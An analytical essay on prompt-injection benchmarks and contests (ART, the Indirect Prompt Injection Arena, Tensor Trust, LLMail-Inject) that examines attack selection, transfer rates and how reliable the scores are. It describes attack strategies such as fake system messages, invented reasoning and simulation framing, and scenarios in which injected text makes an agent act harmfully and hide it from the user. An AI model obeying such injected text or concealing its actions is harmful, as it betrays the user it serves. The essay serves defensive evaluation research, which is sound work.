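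This lets us estimate how the equal quotas changed the scores. If each source model had supplied attacks in proportion to the number of successful attacks on it in the contest, attacks from the other models would have succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with thinking) about 13% of the time, compared with 15% under equal quotas. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate is 54% either way. Both estimates cover only these 14 models and treat the selected attacks as typical of the successful attacks on each model. The quotas made the benchmark somewhat harder for robust models and didn't change the difficulty for weak ones. The distortion is much smaller than in the invented pool of attacks on X and Y.

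The ranking of the models also changed little. Across the 14 models, contest ASR and the success rate of attacks taken from the other models have a Spearman correlation of 0.89. The largest change was o3's move from sixth most robust to first. Zou and colleagues had warned that o3's late entry may have inflated its contest ASR, presumably because participants had a month's worth of tested attacks by then, and the benchmark result supports that warning.

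The benchmark is only slightly unfair to the collection models. On average, attacks from a model's own quota succeed against it 48% of the time, while attacks from other models' quotas succeed 30% of the time. But its own quota is only 1/22 of the benchmark, so this gap raises its overall attack success rate by less than one percentage point. With seven collection models, the same gap would have raised it by two to three points. Spreading the collection over many models is a simple and effective way to limit this kind of bias.

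As with b³, the protection is weaker if related models share weaknesses, and Zou and colleagues report that some do. The clearest example is the Claude models. Attacks found on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking succeeded against the same model without thinking 36% of the time, compared with 23% for attacks found on o3. The two Llama models don't fit this pattern, since attacks found on Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest success rate of all against Llama 3.1 405B, at 25%.

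### Models absent from the contest

Zou and colleagues also tested two models that nobody had attacked in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. Both failed in nearly all scenarios within 100 tries, so the attacks did not rely only on quirks of older models. With only one try, both ranked in the more robust half of the 19 models tested, with o4-mini between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These models may rank well partly because none of them had a quota of its own, but the transfer table suggests that this matters little. The paper compares o4-mini with o3-mini, which is about as capable but much more vulnerable. Two of the 22 quotas came from o3-mini, at two levels of reasoning effort. Even with those two excluded, attacks from the other 12 models in the table succeeded against o3-mini 41% of the time. A more serious concern is that o4-mini was also the judge in these experiments,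 so it graded its own answers. The paper does not report whether this affected the results.

The paper's best-known conclusion is that more capable models are hardly more robust. This is based on a correlation of −0.31, across the 19 models, between vulnerability on the benchmark and accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.17, which is consistent with both no relationship and a fairly strong one.

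### Later scores on a changed test

Anthropic has published ART results in several of its system cards, which describe the tests it ran on new models. In the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says that Gray Swan made a second selection, keeping attacks with "particularly high transfer rates". This makes ART's selection rule closer to the one used for b³. The card does not give the cut-off or name the models Gray Swan used to measure transfer.

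According to The Decoder, a technology news site, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, while attacks on rival models succeeded as much as 92% of the time. Three months later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a success rate of 16.5% at 100 tries for Opus 4.5, which had not changed.

Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors in the benchmark, and Anthropic now reported only indirect attacks, in 19 scenarios. The Opus 4.5 card has one chart for indirect attacks and another that adds direct attacks and jailbreaks (attempts by the user to get past a model's safety rules). The 63% probably comes from the combined chart. If so, the drop to 16.5% reflects both the corrections and the exclusion of direct attacks. Anthropic does not say how large the corrections were or what kind of errors they fixed, so outsiders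 cannot convert the older scores into the newer ones.

In the original contest, Zou and colleagues found average success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones, so leaving out the direct attacks would have raised the average. (The overall rate was 3.5%, so they must have averaged these two figures differently, perhaps by scenario.) In the Opus 4.5 card, however, adding the direct attacks increased the success rate for every model shown. Developers may have concentrated on indirect injection in the meantime, or the second selection may have picked stronger direct attacks than indirect ones.

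The scores since the correction are easier to compare. Each score is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 tries, averaged over the 19 scenarios. The figures for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 come from the Opus 4.8 card, in which Anthropic describes the test in almost the same words.

| Model | With extended thinking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5% (setting not stated) | |
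| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.6% | 14.4% |

Each scenario counts for 5.3 percentage points, so many of these differences amount to one scenario or less. If the 19 scenarios are a sample from a larger set, a score of 10% has a standard error of up to about 7 points. Comparisons between models are more precise, but the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 without thinking is only a third of a scenario.

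Opus 4.6 did worse with thinking than without, which surprised Anthropic because thinking had helped earlier models. Anthropic could not find out why, because Gray Swan does not share the scenarios or the model's outputs. A drawback of this secrecy is that Anthropic cannot tell whether the result reflects a weakness worth fixing or a bad result on a single scenario.

*Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, lists the model's attack success rate as 0.1% at one try and nearly zero at 100. It lists about 18% for Opus 4.6 and 14% for Sonnet 4.6 at one try, but those two figures look much more like the scores for 100 tries in Anthropic's own cards. The scores listed for Mythos Preview may well be right, but its lead at one try cannot be nearly that large.

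### Why the scores fell

The scenarios, attacks and grading all changed as the figures went from near 100% in the original paper to 63%, 16.5% and 5%, so the sequence doesn't measure progress on one test. Within the corrected scores, the fall from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 is about two scenarios out of 19, and Opus 4.8 partly reversed it.

Some of the improvement is probably real. If the attacks had just gone out of date, Opus 4.8 should have done at least as well as Opus 4.7, but it did somewhat worse in both settings. Anthropic also ran a one-week contest in which people attacked the models directly with new attacks. Opus 4.8 again came between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, so the three models ranked in the same order on old and new attacks, though the gap between the two Opus models on ART is small enough to be chance.

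The attacks have also aged. The most common methods in the 2025 contest included fake system messages, invented reasoning written as if the model had already approved the request, and false notices that a new session had begun. All three imitate formats that a developer can teach a model to distrust. A model that has learned this is safer against anyone who copies the old attacks, but it may be no safer against someone who invents a new format. Anthropic similarly calls both the attacks and the scenarios "relatively simple for current systems" in the Opus 4.8 card. In the same card, a program that adapts its attacks broke 57.5% of a different set of scenarios within 200 tries on Opus 4.8 with thinking, compared with 9.6% on ART after 100 tries.

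Training on similar attacks is harder to assess. Anthropic calls the benchmark held-out and says it has no access to the test scenarios. But Gray Swan wrote in its 2025 summary that the laboratories that co-sponsored the contest "get the full attack dataset", and it named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the sponsors. Both statements can be true if the later test uses material that was not in that dataset. Even so, a developer could train a model on tens of thousands of successful attacks from the same contest without seeing a test item, and the test would then contain attacks similar to the training examples. This would not be improper, but it would make the score a poor guide to how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

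But access to the dataset can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind were promised the same data, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro still reached up to 92% at 100 tries in The Decoder's account. Either Anthropic made more use of the data or it did something else that worked better. Running the original 2025 models on the 19 scenarios with the corrected grading would help narrow this down. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored near 100%, the improvement since then would be large whatever its cause, but if it scored 30%, changes to the test would account for most of the apparent fall.

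Zou (2025) argued in a December talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, that fixed benchmarks give a false sense of security, although his own team had built ART, one of the best known. The Claude Sonnet 5 card still reports ART for consistency, with Sonnet 5 about level with Opus 4.8, but Anthropic no longer uses it as its main prompt-injection benchmark because its models have scored close to the best possible for several releases. Anthropic replaced it with 1,130 attacks selected from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. It marks the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the new benchmark as not directly comparable with the others, because participants had attacked those two models during collection.

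## The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena: 2,679 attacks kept and 95 published

In ART, nearly every quota was full, so the contest collected about the same number of attacks against each of the 22 models. Gray Swan used almost the same rule in its next large contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Dziemian and colleagues describe. But some models resisted so well that participants could not fill the quotas for them. The contest collected 44 attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 and 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A score on this benchmark therefore depends mostly on how a model handles attacks that beat weak models.

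Participants competed for $40,000 over three weeks, in 41 scenarios. The agent uses tools such as an email account or an online shop in 18 of them, works on code in 15, and operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in eight. The attacker controls one piece of what the agent reads, such as an email, a comment in a code file or an advertisement on a web page. Participants could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection, because real attackers rarely know so much. That claim is too strong, because the success rates average over everything people tried, including beginners' failures, and a skilled attacker with the same information could do much better.

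### Harm that the user does not notice

An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions for the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant follows them, the user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect an attack.

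A program compared what the agent did with the target. An LLM judge then scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a threshold of 7. The program is needed because a reply can also look innocent when the attack has failed. In one trial, the agent ignored the attack and bought the coffee the user had asked for. The judge passed the reply because it contained nothing suspicious, but the program correctly recorded the attack as a failure. Only 32 of the 41 scenarios used both checks. Seven used only the program, so an attack there could count as a success even if the agent told the user about it, and two used only the judge.

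Requiring concealment widens the gap between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the judge, giving an ASR of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions also passed the judge and the ASR was 0.5%, which implies that it carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini was therefore about eight times as vulnerable as Opus when all harmful actions are counted, and 17 times as vulnerable when only concealed ones are. These ratios are approximate because some scenarios had a single check. Giving a model credit for telling the user what it has done is reasonable, since the user may be able to limit the damage. But a visible attack can still delete files or send money, and about three quarters of Opus's harmful actions were not counted as successes.

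### Quotas that stayed empty

Each stage of the contest removed attacks for a different reason.

| Stage | Attacks left | Share of the previous stage | What decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 271,588 | | |
| Submissions | 67,634 | 25% | The participant, after seeing the reply |
| Successes | 8,648 | 13% | The program and the LLM judge |
| Benchmark | 2,679 | 31% | A quota of nine per model and scenario |
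| Published | 95 | 4% | The organisers, to limit misuse |

The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and a similar share of the submissions and successes.

The quota of nine attacks per pairing left room for roughly 4,600 attacks across the 13 models, three of which skipped the computer-use scenarios because they could not read images. The organisers filled about 60% of those places, compared with 97% in ART. ART needed only five attacks per pairing, and its participants made about 82,000 attempts per model, compared with 21,000 here. The strongest model in the new contest, Opus 4.5, was also harder to beat, and withstood every attack in 24 of 37 scenarios in the two main rounds. Attacks against it succeeded at a steady rate of 0.5% per attempt, so participants would have needed at least 74,000 attempts to fill its quota, but they made 12,000.

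Participants made 1,888 of the attacks, or 70% of the benchmark, against the four open-weight models, Amazon's two Nova models and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They made 337 against the three Claude models combined, fewer than against Gemini alone. GPT-5.1 accounts for only 109 attacks, but that doesn't necessarily mean it is robust, because it was added only for the last round and participants had fewer scenarios in which to beat it.

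Although the quotas were only half-filled, they spread the attacks more evenly across models than a random sample would have. Attacks on Opus 4.5 make up about 0.7% of the successes in the contest and 1.6% of the benchmark, while Gemini's share falls from about 19% to 13%. An equal share would be 7.7% per model.

### Attacks that transfer in one direction

Dziemian and colleagues reran the selected attacks on all 13 models and on two new ones, Gemini 3 Pro and a non-thinking version of Kimi K2. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 12% to 69% of the time, depending on the target. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 0% on Opus 4.5.

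Dziemian and colleagues infer that an attack which overcomes strong safety training exploits something more fundamental in how models follow instructions. Easier scenarios may also explain the result. The attacks from Opus 4.5 come only from scenarios in which participants managed to beat it, and those are probably the easiest for an attacker. Each attack was rerun in the scenario it was written for, so the attacks from Opus probably had easier conditions than those from Qwen, which must cover at least 31 scenarios. Comparing the two sets only within the scenarios where Opus failed would separate the quality of the attacks from the ease of the scenarios, but they do not report such a comparison. In ART, the quotas were nearly full, so every model supplied attacks from nearly all scenarios, and the attacks from robust models still transferred best. This indirect evidence suggests that the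 effect is probably real, but the figures of 44% to 81% may exaggerate it.

Because attacks from different sources transfer so differently, a model's score depends on how many attacks each source supplied. If source model i supplied n(i) attacks, and a share r(i) of them succeed on the model being scored, then

published score = Σ n(i) r(i) / 2,679,

while a score that gives every source equal weight would be

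equal-weight score = Σ r(i) / 13.

Opus 4.5's published score is 2.5%, or about 67 successful runs. The 44 attacks that originally broke Opus 4.5 succeeded against it again at least half the time, which accounts for at least 22 of those runs. The 150 attacks that originally broke Sonnet 4.5 succeeded against Opus 4.5 at least 12% of the time, which accounts for at least 18 more. So at least 40 of the roughly 67 successes came from attacks that originally broke these two models, though those attacks make up only 7% of the benchmark.

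The stated rates imply that Opus 4.5 would score between 5% and about 9% if each source had equal weight, two to four times its published score. The low figure assumes success rates of 50% for Opus's own attacks, 12% for Sonnet's, 1% each for those from GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and zero for the other eight sources. The high figure assumes that all 44 of Opus's own attacks succeed again. Since there were only 67 successes in total, this leaves hardly any for the other sources beyond their stated minimums.

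Equal weights would raise other models' scores too, because attacks that beat robust models work well on nearly every model. But Qwen3 VL already has the highest score, 53%, so its score cannot double. The published scores make Qwen look 21 times as vulnerable as Opus, and equal weights would reduce that ratio. The published weighting suits a developer who expects mostly crude attacks, but equal weights are more suitable for one worried about attackers who can beat the best models.

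### The cost of having been attacked

Dziemian and colleagues left each model's own attacks in its score. This matters a lot for Opus 4.5, even though it has the smallest quota. Without its own attacks, it would score between 0.9% and 1.7% instead of 2.5%. A new model as robust as Opus 4.5 would get that lower score, and could look almost three times as secure because it wasn't in the contest. In ART, a model's own quota also added about a percentage point or less, but this hardly mattered when scores were 20% or more.

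For weak models the effect is small. About half of the attacks collected against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded against it again, close to its overall score of 45%, so removing them would change little. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 16%, an improvement too large to be explained by its lack of a quota. Kimi K2 is an even clearer case. Participants attacked the thinking version, which should have put it at a disadvantage, but it scored 30%, better than the 35% of the version without thinking.

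### Two rankings from one contest

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the contest by a wide margin, but Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse on the benchmark. This is partly because computer use, where Gemini was weakest, counts for less in the benchmark than in the contest. In computer use, 16.2% of attempts against Gemini succeeded, nearly twice its rate with tools. Computer use accounts for eight of the 41 scenarios but only 230 of the 2,679 attacks, because few attempts succeeded there against most models.

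The quota also limits how much a single productive method can contribute. Once participants had nine successes against Gemini in a scenario, further ones raised its contest ASR but could not add to its share of the benchmark. Successes against Gemini came faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found a working method and were reusing it. The contest ASR measures how often people succeeded when they targeted Gemini, whereas the benchmark measures how often Gemini is compromised by attacks that have already beaten some model, usually a different one. An attacker who knows which model an agent uses will behave more like the contestants, so the contest's ranking is the better guide to that threat, despite the uneven effort behind it.

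The most successful strategy also differed between the contest and the benchmark. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, using language models and some manual checking. In the contest, the most successful strategy was to plant invented reasoning that resembles the model's own thoughts, which worked in 4.3% of attempts. On the benchmark, attacks that imitate the format of a conversation or a tool command succeeded most often, at around 30%, compared with 27% for invented reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that invented reasoning transfers less well because the expected format differs between models.

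That may be right, but the strategies had similar success rates in the contest. The three that led on the benchmark had succeeded in 3.7% to 4.0% of contest attempts. An average attempt used four strategies, and a single participant could make a great many attempts in one style, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The benchmark's figures also depend on which models its attacks came from. GPT and Claude models were especially susceptible to fake formatting, while open-weight models had some weaknesses that did not rank highly for other models. A benchmark with more attacks from GPT and Claude might well have produced yet another ranking.

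### Four people, 98 attacks

The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack that differed from another by one word counted as new. To find near-copies, Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks that were very similar in meaning, and found five groups that each covered at least three scenarios. The largest group has 63 attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 present the conversation as a simulation that the injected text controls.

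Four of the five groups each came from a single user, and these four users supplied 98 attacks in total. Nine users contributed to the remaining group of 19. CAISI suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses that the models share. A template that beats nine models is good evidence of this, although it is one person's idea repeated 63 times. The true repetition is probably higher, because the method does not count near-copies that stay within one or two scenarios.

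Repetition also makes the benchmark less precise than its size suggests. With 2,679 independent attacks, a score of 50% would have a standard error of about one percentage point. If the attacks provided only as much information as 300 independent ones (an assumed figure), the standard error would be about three points, and the difference between Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier could easily be due to chance.

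### What the 95 public attacks can test

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes the 95 public attacks as safe to publish because they do not compromise proprietary systems. The attacks had beaten Qwen3 VL but no closed model. This reasoning does less to protect people who run Qwen, but anyone can download the model and search for attacks in private, so the release probably gave attackers little they could not have found themselves.

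The 95 published attacks are about a third of the benchmark's 276 attacks from Qwen. Presumably most of the others had beaten at least one closed model. The organisers withheld the attacks that would reveal something about closed models, so every closed model in the experiment scores zero on the public set by construction. A company that tests a new closed model on the 95 attacks and gets a score near zero learns almost nothing about the model's security.

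A score slightly above zero would not mean much either. The organisers judged transfer from one run per model, so some attacks will have failed by chance. An attack that works 5% of the time on each of the ten closed models has about a 60% chance of failing on all ten. When someone reruns the 95 attacks, a few may succeed on a closed model that has not changed. This is regression to the mean, which usually lowers a success rate but can only raise this one, because the organisers selected attacks that had failed. A company could easily mistake the rise from zero for evidence that an update had made its model less secure.

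The public set is more useful for checking that the test software works and for comparing open-weight models, though only on attacks that beat Qwen. The organisers also released the scenarios and grading software, so researchers can test models with their own attacks, and they offer to run the full benchmark on request. For a closed model, either option is much better than using the 95 attacks.

### Which attacks the developers received

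Partner laboratories received the complete attack data for their own models and for the open-weight ones. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received the data for all models, and CAISI plans to use it to advise on future contests and improve its own tests. According to Dziemian, the laboratories get the data "to train defenses", while a held-out portion keeps the benchmark usable.

A developer may already have much of the benchmark to train on. If the complete data include the attacks chosen for the benchmark, Anthropic received the 337 that had succeeded against Claude models and the 957 that had succeeded against open-weight models, or 48% of the total. The rest had succeeded against other companies' closed models, and most of them fail on Claude. At least 40 of the roughly 67 successes against Opus 4.5 came from attacks that had already succeeded against Claude models. Anthropic could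 therefore remove most of the weaknesses this benchmark detects in Opus 4.5 by training on data that the organisers gave it for that purpose.

Sharing the data is sensible, since the contest would be of limited use if the people who can fix the weaknesses never saw them. But as with ART, it raises doubt about whether a later model's low score would carry over to unfamiliar attacks. The organisers' remedy is to hold new contests with new scenarios and current models, ideally every quarter.

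### A new contest with 28 scenarios

The "IPI benchmark" in Anthropic's recent system cards comes from one of these later contests. The cards cite the paper by Dziemian and colleagues, but Anthropic explains in the Claude Opus 5 card that participants attacked models in a new set of 28 scenarios. The benchmark dates from the first quarter of 2026 and has 1,130 attacks. Opus 4.5's 2.5% on the older set and Opus 5's scores on the newer one therefore come from different tests.

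The scenarios cover tool use, coding and computer use, and involve harm that is hard to undo, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making payments. Their designers aimed to match the difficulty of the real tasks that current models can do. Anthropic does not say whether the 28 scenarios came from a longer list.

The selection rule changed too. After removing duplicates, Anthropic and its partners kept attacks with "high transferability across target models". They did not give the cut-off, the size of the pool or a full list of the models. Like the b³ rule, this removes strong attacks that work on only one model, but it should also remove many attacks that work only on weak models, which made up much of the earlier benchmark.

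Anthropic treats the scores of GPT-5.5 and its own Sonnet 5 as comparable because neither model was in the contest, unlike Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Sonnet 5 is closely related to Sonnet 4.6. If related models share weaknesses, a set that favours attacks on Sonnet 4.6 is harder for other Claude models than for models unrelated to any in the contest. Anthropic may also have had an advantage, if it received the attacks on Sonnet 4.6 under the same arrangement as before. It says that its models were never trained on the environments in its internal browser test, but does not say the same about this benchmark.

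The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within one try and within 15. Most of the scores are from the Opus 5 card of July 2026, and the one for Fable 5 is from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reproduces Anthropic's chart.

| Model | One try | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 2.8% |
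| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 43.9% |

The differences among the Claude models rest on very few attacks. A success rate of 0.2% on 1,130 attacks is about two successes, and 0.5% is about six. If the attacks are spread evenly, there are about 40 per scenario, and one more successful attack in an otherwise unbroken scenario adds about 1.3 percentage points to the 15-try score, which is more than the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. (This assumes one run per attack; Anthropic does not say how many runs it used.) *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model with different safeguards, so Mythos 5 and Fable 5 should score almost the same. On this benchmark alone, even the improvement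 from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 could be chance.

The lead over OpenAI's models is much too large for that. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% corresponds to about 35 successful attacks, against two for Opus 5. Those successes seem to be concentrated in a few scenarios, since 15 independent tries at 3.1% each would include at least one success 38% of the time, and the reported figure is 20%. Anthropic tested the Claude models without extra safeguards but tested the rivals through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards, so the true gap between the models may be wider. A one-week contest in which people wrote new attacks for 11 other scenarios found a similar difference, with 0.19% of attacks succeeding against Sonnet 5 and 3.08% against GPT-5.5.

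The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the Opus 5 scores in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He says that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A fixed set of 1,130 attacks contains only specific cases, so even a perfect score would be compatible with his view.

Claude models are close to perfect scores on this benchmark, which for them has nearly reached the point at which Anthropic dropped its predecessor, ART. In September 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the benchmark, but Mythos 5.1 could improve on Opus 5 by at most two percentage points, or about two attacks. The same small margin limits what the benchmark can show about Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

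## LLMail-Inject and Tensor Trust: old attacks replayed on other models

The organisers of b³, ART and the Arena kept their best attacks private, so outsiders can hardly check how well those attacks work on newer models. Two older projects, Tensor Trust and LLMail-Inject, published nearly everything they collected, and researchers have since tried the attacks on models that did not exist when people wrote them. Three papers tested old attacks on GPT-5 mini and reported ASRs from 3% to 47%.

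### Tensor Trust

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins et al., 2023) describes an online game in which GPT-3.5 Turbo guards each player's bank account. The player writes instructions that should make the model reply "access granted" only to a secret code. Other players, who see neither the instructions nor the code, try to rob the account. They can hijack the model so that it grants access without the code, or get it to reveal the code and then use it. The 2023 paper reports 126,808 attacks, of which 69,906 were distinct. The number of attacks had passed 563,000 by the time the paper was presented at ICLR (Toyer, Watkins et al., 2024).

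The researchers built a hijacking test from 1,586 attacks that players had used on more than one account and that had succeeded against at least one. They paired these at random with defences from other accounts, ran the pairs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant 1.2 and PaLM 2, and kept those in which the attack succeeded on at least two of the three models. They then removed by hand the pairs that even a well-behaved model could be expected to get wrong, for instance because the access code was itself an attack. This left 775 pairs. The same procedure produced 569 pairs from 2,326 attempts at extracting the code. Together, the two test sets are about 1% the size of the 2023 pool.

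An attack had to beat an unfamiliar defence on at least one model other than the game's own. This rule should remove many attacks that depend on a quirk of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Players had found some of these quirks; for example, the rare word "artisanlib" often made the model ignore its instructions.

Of the models tested, GPT-4 resisted hijacking best by a wide margin, and it still accepted most of the correct codes. Claude 2 and the smaller Llama 2 models also resisted many attacks, but they rejected many correct codes too. Toyer and colleagues could distinguish these results because they measured both resistance to attacks and acceptance of correct codes. The three models used in the filter were bound to do badly.

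The researchers also tried the attacks on real chatbots, asking for a joke about Kim Jong Un. They chose three attacks that had shown promise on one wording of the request and tried them on ten wordings with ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots. The other two did no better than a block of irrelevant text, which looks like regression to the mean. To get bomb-making instructions from Bing Chat and Notion AI, the researchers had to rewrite the attacks further by hand.

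Some of the attacks still worked when Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) ran the Tensor Trust test on GPT-5 mini in *IH-Challenge*. They succeeded 14% of the time when the defence was in the system message, which has the highest priority, and 24% when it was in the developer message, one level below. After the researchers trained the model to put higher-priority instructions first, the rates fell to 6% and 9%. The model's score barely changed on a version of the test in which it was allowed to comply (91% before training, 90% after), so it had not simply learned to refuse.

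That check matters because every item in the main test is an attack, so a model that always refuses gets a perfect score. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that another training method cut the ASR on Tensor Trust from about 79% to between 9% and 18%, depending on the variant. But the variants' ranking on Tensor Trust closely matched their ranking by how readily they refused unsafe requests in general.

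### An email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which people sent emails to a simulated assistant that could read its user's inbox and send messages. The attacker's email had to make the assistant send a message the user had not asked for. The assistant ran on either Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o mini. There were four scenarios. The assistant read two emails in the first, which was the simplest, and ten in the second. In the third and fourth, a search system selected which emails reached the model, and in the fourth the attacker also had to obtain budget figures.

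The contest had five defence configurations. One marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions. Another uses a classifier to detect injections, and a third uses an LLM judge. The fourth, TaskTracker, checks the model's internal activations for signs that an email has diverted it from the user's task. The fifth combines all of these. Participants knew which defence they faced and could adapt to it.

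To succeed fully, an email had to reach the model, get past the defence and make the assistant call its sending tool with the right recipient and content. The contest drew 839 participants and 461,640 attempts, including 208,095 unique attacks. The organisers released the contest's code and all the attempts, including failures, leaving the choice of selection rule to whoever uses the data.

### The replay and its comparison scores

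In a version of the paper revised in October 2026, the organisers replayed attacks from the contest on four other models without optimising the attacks again. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, did best, but 22% still succeeded. The paper contrasts these results with much lower attack success rates for the same models on other benchmarks, at most 0.2% for GPT-5.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) report the lower scores in *Meta-SecAlign*. They trained an open-weight model of the same name to resist injections and compared it with commercial models. The table also includes two of their benchmarks on which GPT-5 scored above 0.2%. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test agents that use tools, WASP tests agents that browse the web, and SEP tests whether a model obeys a stray instruction in the text it is processing. The Meta-SecAlign scores are for the 70-billion-parameter version.

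| Model | LLMail-Inject replay | AgentDojo | WASP, full attack | InjecAgent | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 20.4% | 2.4% | 22.7% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | | | | |
| Meta-SecAlign | 32% | 1.9% | 0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.5% | 52.6% |

The contrast is much less clear with SEP included. On SEP, GPT-5 is more vulnerable than in the replay, and also more vulnerable than GPT-4o, although it does better than GPT-4o on the other tests. Chen and colleagues note that commercial models handle injections well in agentic tasks but poorly in simple instruction-following tasks. One possible reason is that a harmless request hidden in a text looks less suspicious than an order to transfer money. A request to send a short email falls somewhere between the two.

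Low scores on AgentDojo and WASP are also weak evidence of security. Llama 3.3 70B had no special training against injections, yet only 14.7% of the AgentDojo attacks and 2.4% of the full WASP attacks succeeded against it. Because an undefended model nearly passes these tests, they cannot show much about GPT-5. In Meta-SecAlign's own results on another benchmark, AlpacaFarm, the model's ASR was 0.5% with fixed attacks and 47.1% when a program optimised the attacks against it. The replay's 32% for this model is therefore not surprising, although it may partly reflect how the test was set up. The model was trained not to follow instructions in a special input slot, and emails placed anywhere else would bypass most of that training.

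### Which attacks, and what counted as success

*LLMail-Inject* does not say which attacks went into the replay. A rate of 22% would be alarming across all submitted attacks but unremarkable across a few hundred of the best.

The replay probably did not cover the whole pool. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, count 41,173 successes in the contest's first phase, about 9% of the attempts in both phases. If 47% of the whole pool worked on GPT-5 mini, the attacks would be several times as effective on a newer model as on the older ones they targeted. The contest's defences must have blocked some attacks that would otherwise have worked, but probably not enough to explain such a large difference.

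If the replay covered only successes, the published rates apply to a small part of the pool. After removing duplicates, Cheng and Tsao had 22,899 first-phase successes, or about 11% of the unique attacks. Suppose that 22% of these work on GPT-5 and that none of the other attacks do. The rate for the whole pool is then

0.11 × 22% ≈ 2.4%.

The real rate would be somewhat higher, since some attacks that failed on the old models would work on GPT-5. But selection on past success could by itself explain most of the difference between 22% and the low scores on agentic benchmarks.

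How the replay counted successes is also unclear. A later passage in *LLMail-Inject* implies that an attack succeeded if it caused an unauthorised tool call, whereas the contest also required the right recipient and content. If the replay dropped those conditions, it counted some attacks that the contest would have rejected, such as one that makes the assistant send an empty message to the wrong person.

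### The same model at 2.83%

Cheng and Tsao, who work at the security company Trend Micro, also ran their 22,899 attacks on GPT-5 mini. They used OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents with many tools, and added no defences. Of the attacks, 649 (2.83%) worked. Cheng and Tsao attribute this low rate to better safety training in newer models. But in the organisers' replay, 47% of attacks worked on the same model, so training cannot be the whole explanation.

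A different choice of attacks does not easily explain the gap. Both sets probably consist of past successes, and a different mix of scenarios would not be enough, because the highest rate Cheng and Tsao found in any scenario was 7.13%. It is also unlikely that the organisers got their result by picking only the strongest attacks. If just 649 of the 22,899 attacks work on GPT-5 mini, a subset with a 47% success rate can contain at most about 1,400 attacks, and to be that large it must include all 649. Nobody could have picked those out so precisely from results on Phi-3 and GPT-4o mini. This limit is rough, since outcomes vary from run to run, and it would not apply if the replay relied mainly on attacks from the contest's second phase, which Cheng and Tsao left out.

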